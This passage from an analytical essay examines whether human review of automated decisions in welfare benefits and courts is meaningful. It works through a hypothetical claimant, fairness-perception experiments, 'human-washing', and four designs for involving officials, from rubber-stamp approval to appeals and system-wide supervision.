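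These findings may not apply to newer systems. Most of the tools in the review use simple statistical methods and produce a score or a category, which a judge can easily put aside. A language model can give an official a finished letter with fluent reasons, and she may find it harder to form her own view after reading it than after seeing a four on a six-point scale. Most of the research also comes from American criminal courts, where judges are used to exercising discretion and are more secure in their jobs than a benefits official with a daily quota.

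### Do people find reviewed decisions fairer?

People generally rate decisions by machines as less fair than the same decisions by human judges. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human review removes this difference. Across two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say.

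The third procedure eliminated the gap for participants as a whole, even when the human gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. The gap disappeared among white and conservative participants, but it only narrowed among Black liberals. One possible reason is that people who expect officials to treat them unfairly are less reassured when an official makes the final decision.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) discusses evidence that the mere presence of human oversight may not make an algorithm's decisions seem fairer. Courts may be a special case because most people already associate them with a human judge. Chen and colleagues also asked about human reviewers who had the final say, whereas "oversight" can involve much less authority.

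*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) helps to explain why a human makes a difference. The researchers held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but mostly incapable of subjective or morally complex judgments. They valued "negotiability", the possibility of going beyond formal criteria and working around the system. Pryce may well think a reviewed decision is fairer if she imagines that the reviewer could listen to her and make an exception, but an official who has ten seconds per file and must justify every departure from the machine's output cannot do so.

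Other measures besides human review can make machine decisions seem fairer. In a 2022 article, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, who also worked on the new experiments, found that people thought better of an AI judge if it gave the parties a hearing or if its decisions were easier to interpret. A benefits agency could provide both without requiring an official to approve hundreds of files a day.

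Trust in the institution can also change independently of people's sense of control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed people in the United Kingdom descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply when the descriptions made clear that people could not understand or challenge the decisions, or that the government could no longer do without the system.

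### Why perceived fairness is poor evidence of effective review

Participants in these experiments react to a description of a procedure without seeing how many mistakes the reviewer catches, so their answers are not evidence that the reviewer catches any. Chen and colleagues found that careful and cursory reviews closed the fairness gap about equally well, although a careful reviewer would probably catch many more mistakes. An agency that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore have no reason to pay for careful review.

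Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Green's second claim, made in 2022, was that human oversight gives governments a false sense of security. The experiments by Chen and colleagues support this claim better than the court studies do, and suggest that members of the public can be falsely reassured too.

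Someone who believes a person has checked her case may also be less likely to challenge the result. If Pryce's letter said that an official had reviewed her claim, she might assume the official knew something she did not, and not appeal. Her appeal might have been the agency's best chance of learning that its address records were wrong. A superficial review could therefore leave more mistakes in place than a notice saying that a computer had made the decision.

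Perceived fairness still matters because people are more willing to accept a decision, even an unfavourable one, when they think the procedure was fair. But an agency has to test its reviewers to find out whether they are effective. It could slip files with known mistakes into an official's daily work, along with files the system got right, and count how many of each she overrides. The two counts would give the agency its own values for *d* and *f*. To estimate *e*, it would also need to thoroughly investigate a random sample of the system's decisions, including those nobody had complained about.

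## Does shared fallibility justify human review of AI-assisted decisions?

An agency that tests its reviewers with known mistakes learns how many errors they catch, but not whether review gives people what the philosophical arguments say they are owed. Most of those arguments oppose replacing the human decision-maker with a machine, while much of the law requires only that a human can review the result. Review satisfies the arguments only if the reviewer judges the person's case herself, and even then her fallibility is rarely why it satisfies them.

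### From deciding to reviewing

The ICML paper *The right to human decision* describes a right that makes important AI decisions, such as those on housing loans, "subject to review by human decision-makers with final decision-making authority". Despite its name, this is mainly a right to review. The paper compares three forms of it: contesting an AI decision before a human reviewer, opting out in favour of a human, and excluding machines from some kinds of decision. Pryce can contest a decision only after it is made and opt out only beforehand, but a ban on machine decisions protects her even if she does nothing.

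The paper examines arguments for and against the right and concludes that governments must solve several practical problems before they implement it. Its abstract does not appeal to shared fallibility. It singles out the problem of the blurred line between human and AI decisions, which also matters for review. If the official who hears Pryce's complaint uses an assistant program to read the file and draft her reasons, a machine may be deciding Pryce's challenge to another machine's decision.

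An abstract on OxTalks, Oxford University's listing of talks, describes three possible grounds for a right to a human decision: human dignity, the wish to be judged by someone who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. Shared fallibility isn't one of them, although parts of that rationale could come under dignity or democratic values. The speaker suggests that broader principles of justice may often achieve more than an individual right.

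### What each argument asks of a reviewer

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want judges to live under the law they apply. The official who approves three hundred benefit stops a day meets this condition, because she could one day claim the same benefit. But their argument also requires her to apply the law, and she doesn't if she approves a stop without reading the file. She is subject to the law however she does her job, so an agency can meet the first condition just by employing ordinary citizens.

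A reviewer can show mercy only if the rules let her depart from the usual result and she knows enough about the person to see a reason to do so. Ober and Tasioulas (2024) point out in the Oxford white paper *AI Ethics with Aristotle* that the same merciful sentence means something different when it comes from a machine, because a machine cannot express fellow feeling for the offender. A judge who signs a lenient sentence that a program recommended doesn't express fellow feeling either, unless she has thought about the offender herself.

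Under Susienka's argument, the reviewer must endorse the decision for the particular person it affects and take responsibility for it. Pryce can learn whom to complain about from a signature, but the signature doesn't show that the signer considered what losing the rent money would do to her.

Readiness to doubt is the most awkward demand, because a reviewer can doubt her own judgment as well as the system's. An official who knows that she often makes mistakes may conclude that the software is probably right and approve the stop. To help Pryce, she has to suspect that the address record is wrong and be willing to check it.

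A bare signature therefore fails the demands for mercy, responsibility and doubt, and meets the demand for exposure only halfway.

### Override and blame

Susienka expects officials to rarely use a power to override automated decisions. She accepts that the power looks like a reasonable compromise at first, since a human would endorse the result and sign the paperwork, but officials face psychological and institutional pressure to agree. An agency that relieved the pressure would lose some of the savings it bought the system for, because an official who spends twenty minutes on each file might as well decide the claim herself.

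The American bail judges are a partial counterexample, since many often overrode the score. But the number of overrides isn't central to Susienka's argument, because an official who reads Pryce's file, agrees with the system and stands by the result has borne the moral weight without overriding anything. Susienka argues more convincingly that this arrangement puts layers of distance between the decision-maker and the person affected, which weakens the sense of responsibility. For example, the official can tell herself that the system found the fraud, and the engineers can tell themselves that an official checked.

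Susienka quotes a warning by Karen Yeung, rapporteur for the Council of Europe's *Responsibility and AI* (2019), that reviewers may become "moral crumple zones", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Yeung describes such reviewers as "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault". They control only part of the system, but developers and organisations can conveniently blame them when it does harm. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, Just Tech's overview of American legislation, traces the term "moral crumple zone" to the researcher Madeleine Elish and suggests asking what training reviewers have, what pressure they are under to accept recommendations, and whether they may reject them.

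Yeung worries about the reviewer and Susienka about the person reviewed, but the same arrangement can wrong both. If Pryce loses her home and the agency disciplines the official who clicked "approve", someone has been held responsible for the mistake, but nobody ever considered whether Pryce should lose her benefit.

A fairer agency would blame each party for what it controlled: the manager for the quota, the contractor for the address matching, and the official for what she could have discovered in the time she had. The Council of Europe's *Focus on responsible AI* (2019), which summarises Yeung's study, similarly calls on governments to make the companies that design and deploy AI bear the consequences of the harm it does.

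An official's legal title may also hide how little she controls. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, separates laws that treat the human overseer as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input". Pryce's official is called a final decision-maker, but her quota of three hundred files makes her work much more like that of a supply chain input. Goldenfein also says that empirical studies consistently find that human oversight does not improve performance. That claim is too strong, because the court in Dane County probably did better than its risk score would have alone.

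### Approving an output or deciding afresh

Pryce's agency could involve its officials in four ways, which satisfy the arguments to different degrees:

| Design | Judgment by someone under the same law | Mercy | Personal responsibility | Readiness to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | In name | Unlikely | In name | Weak |
| Fresh decision before seeing the output | Yes | If the law allows discretion | Yes | Strong |
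| Appeal on request | For those who appeal | If the law allows discretion | For those who appeal | Strong if the official starts afresh |
| Supervision of the whole system | No | Only as a general policy | For the system, not the case | Strong about patterns |

If an official must approve every stop, Pryce's payments continue until someone does. At ten seconds a file, one official can approve 1,000 stops in under three hours, so the delay is trivial, but nearly all the system's mistakes will go uncorrected. At twenty minutes a file, they would take her about nine weeks. *Strange Loops* distinguishes actual human involvement from the appearance of it, and an agency in a hurry will be tempted to settle for the second.

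Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. Officials used to ask whether Pryce's brother lived with her, whereas the system checks whether a record links a second adult to her address. Even an official with more time to check the system's work carefully may confirm that the record exists and still be wrong about the brother.

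A variant of this design lets the machine make only favourable decisions. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid, adopts the rule that a system "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. Under that rule, Pryce's agency could renew benefits automatically and reserve its officials' time for reviewing proposals to stop them. It would overpay some people while their cases waited for review. The rule protects claimants only if officials properly examine the cases, because if they approve every proposed stop, the system is effectively rejecting people on its own.

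In the second design, the official decides before she sees the system's output. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a version in which a human and an AI system judge each case independently and a second human decides if they disagree, so at least one human approves every final decision. Across six datasets, the method improved on human-only strategies and cost less.

Having one official decide every claim and a second settle any disagreements with Pryce's system would cost much more than letting the system decide alone. Suppose officials get 85 per cent of claims right, the system gets 95 per cent right, and their mistakes are independent. Among 1,000 claims, the first official and the system would disagree about 185, and the second official would get about 28 of those wrong. The first official and the system would agree on the wrong answer in another seven or eight. That makes about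 35 mistakes, compared with 50 if the system decided every claim. The agency would pay for 1,185 human decisions to avoid about 15 mistakes.

The improvement depends on the official and the system making independent errors. If both rely on the address database, both will place the brother at Pryce's home, and no second official will review the claim. Hiding the system's recommendation from the official is also difficult. If she receives only the claims that the system recommends stopping, she knows its recommendation before she opens the file, so the agency would have to mix in claims that the system had passed.

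Even so, this design satisfies the arguments best. An official who decides first has to find her own reasons, and she can explain them to Pryce. The delay costs the agency money, but Pryce loses nothing because her payments continue. A new applicant, however, receives no payments while an official and a program each consider the claim, and may fall behind with the rent. An agency might therefore reasonably let a program approve first payments by itself, but have an official decide afresh whether to stop or refuse payments.

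### Opt-outs and appeals

The third design lets the system stop Pryce's payment and gives her a human hearing if she asks. Ober and Tasioulas propose a human right that includes such appeals and covers decisions with a significant bearing on people's rights, duties or basic interests, such as eligibility for welfare benefits. They would forbid AI systems to make some of these decisions. For the rest, people could either opt out beforehand or appeal to a human afterwards. They leave it to the public, with help from experts, to work out which decisions belong in each category, and they expect countries to differ.

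They acknowledge the pressure to automate, citing backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Against it they set three values that they think AI judges are badly placed to provide:

- Explanation: the reasons given should be the ones that produced the decision. A program called Lex Machina predicts patent cases about as well as leading lawyers do, but it partly relies on the names of the judge and the parties.
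- Accountability: someone should have chosen to apply the law in this case and be answerable for it.
- Solidarity: the judge should share the human condition of the person judged, including its limitations and vulnerabilities.

All three qualities concern how someone reaches a decision, and the machine's first decision has none of them. An appeal could still be enough, because an official who considers the claim afresh can supply them to anyone who wants them, and people who only want their money quickly need not wait for a review. That is a good reason to allow review on request. But it assumes that people who don't appeal have chosen not to, when some of them never understood the letter. Pryce also has no rent money while she waits, unless the agency keeps paying her until it has heard the appeal, which means accepting that it will overpay some people.

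If an official takes four months to decide a claim and a program takes a day, few people who need help with their rent can wait for the official, even if they have the right to opt out of the automated decision. The Biden White House's guideline *Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback* partly recognises this problem. It says people should be able to opt out "where appropriate" and also have access to a person who can quickly put problems right.

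An appeal does little good if the reviewer starts from the system's answer. Crootof describes courts where a program could make the first assessment and a human with AI assistance could hear the appeal. If the person reviewing Pryce's appeal sees the same fraud score, the review may be just another approval of that score.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of submissions on AI ethics, quotes the academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, who argue that people should have a right to human review whenever AI has assisted a decision, even if a human made it. Agencies that already have an official approve each decision might object that no further review is due. But the proposed right would fill a gap in Article 22 of the GDPR, under which a person loses the right to human intervention once an official's part in the decision counts as meaningful. The study also notes that existing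 appeal procedures are based on the assumption that the reviewer will be human, although an AI system could review decisions too. Lawmakers who want a human reviewer therefore need to specify one in the law, a requirement that Brazil's law no longer includes.

### Appeals that correct the system

Suppose the system wrongly stops 50 claims, 20 of those claimants appeal, and officials restore 16 of the payments. The other 34 people still have no benefit. The Psyche magazine essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* argues that the people who appeal will tend to be richer and better educated. One of its examples is the International Baccalaureate, which cancelled its exams in 2020 and estimated grades for 175,000 students, partly from data about their schools. If each family could have appealed, wealthier ones would probably have won more corrections, including some that their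 children did not deserve. Students whose grades were too high would have had no reason to appeal.

The essay therefore proposes letting people challenge the system instead of their own result. A reviewer would ask whether the designers had built in a high error rate, whether vulnerable groups suffered most of the errors, and whether the designers could justify their choices given the best technology available. An auditor or ombudsman would enforce this right, because individual lawsuits give a distorted picture of how a system performs. The proposal provides a procedure for something like Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

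Michigan's experience supports the essay's concern with systems. While the state's unemployment agency was wrongly accusing thousands of people of fraud through MiDAS, its revenue rose from $3 million to $69 million. Even if the agency had refunded the people who appealed, it would still have had a strong financial reason to keep accusing everyone else.

But an audit next year will not help Pryce pay her rent this month. The agency may also learn from her appeal that its database confuses a postal address with a home, which it could not learn from its error rates. It could then search for every other claim it had stopped for the same reason, temporarily restore those payments and write to the claimants. This would answer much of the essay's objection, because her appeal would help people who never appealed, though not those harmed by a fault that nobody had reported.

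The fourth design, supervision of the whole system, could find some of those faults. It adds no delay for claimants and costs far less than reading every file, but mistakes continue until a supervisor notices a pattern. Supervisors may never notice a fault that affects three families a year. They also need the power to change the rules, not just report on them. Crootof warns that legal rules become harder to change once officials have translated them into software.

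Supervision satisfies the argument from doubt if the supervisors look for mistakes, but under supervision alone nobody considers Pryce's case. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, proposes combining it with other kinds of human involvement, "before, after, and above the loop". He concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed on every count, from accuracy to dignity. This seems too harsh, given that Uber's drivers successfully relied on Article 22 in Amsterdam. But his remedy would suit Pryce's agency well. Officials could examine the second-adult rule before the system used it, hear appeals afterwards, and monitor the results throughout.

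### Where fallibility matters

Officials' mistakes do not make any of these designs work better, and they are why approvals and appeals can leave an agency with more errors than it started with. An official who never made a mistake could still satisfy both Susienka's argument and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's.

Ober and Tasioulas come closer to arguing from shared fallibility than the other defenders of review. They think that even a conscious machine with a mind of its own would not share the human outlook, so people would lose solidarity if it judged them. They develop this argument for courts, and it applies much better to Pryce's sentence than to the question of where her brother sleeps, because an official can sympathize with Pryce and still believe what the database says about him.

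If the judge at Pryce's trial sees the fraud score, her decision is AI-assisted, and the second design would suit her too. She could write down a provisional sentence before seeing the score, then explain any change. Such a note would have shown whether the judge in *Loomis* was right that the COMPAS scores made no difference to the sentence.
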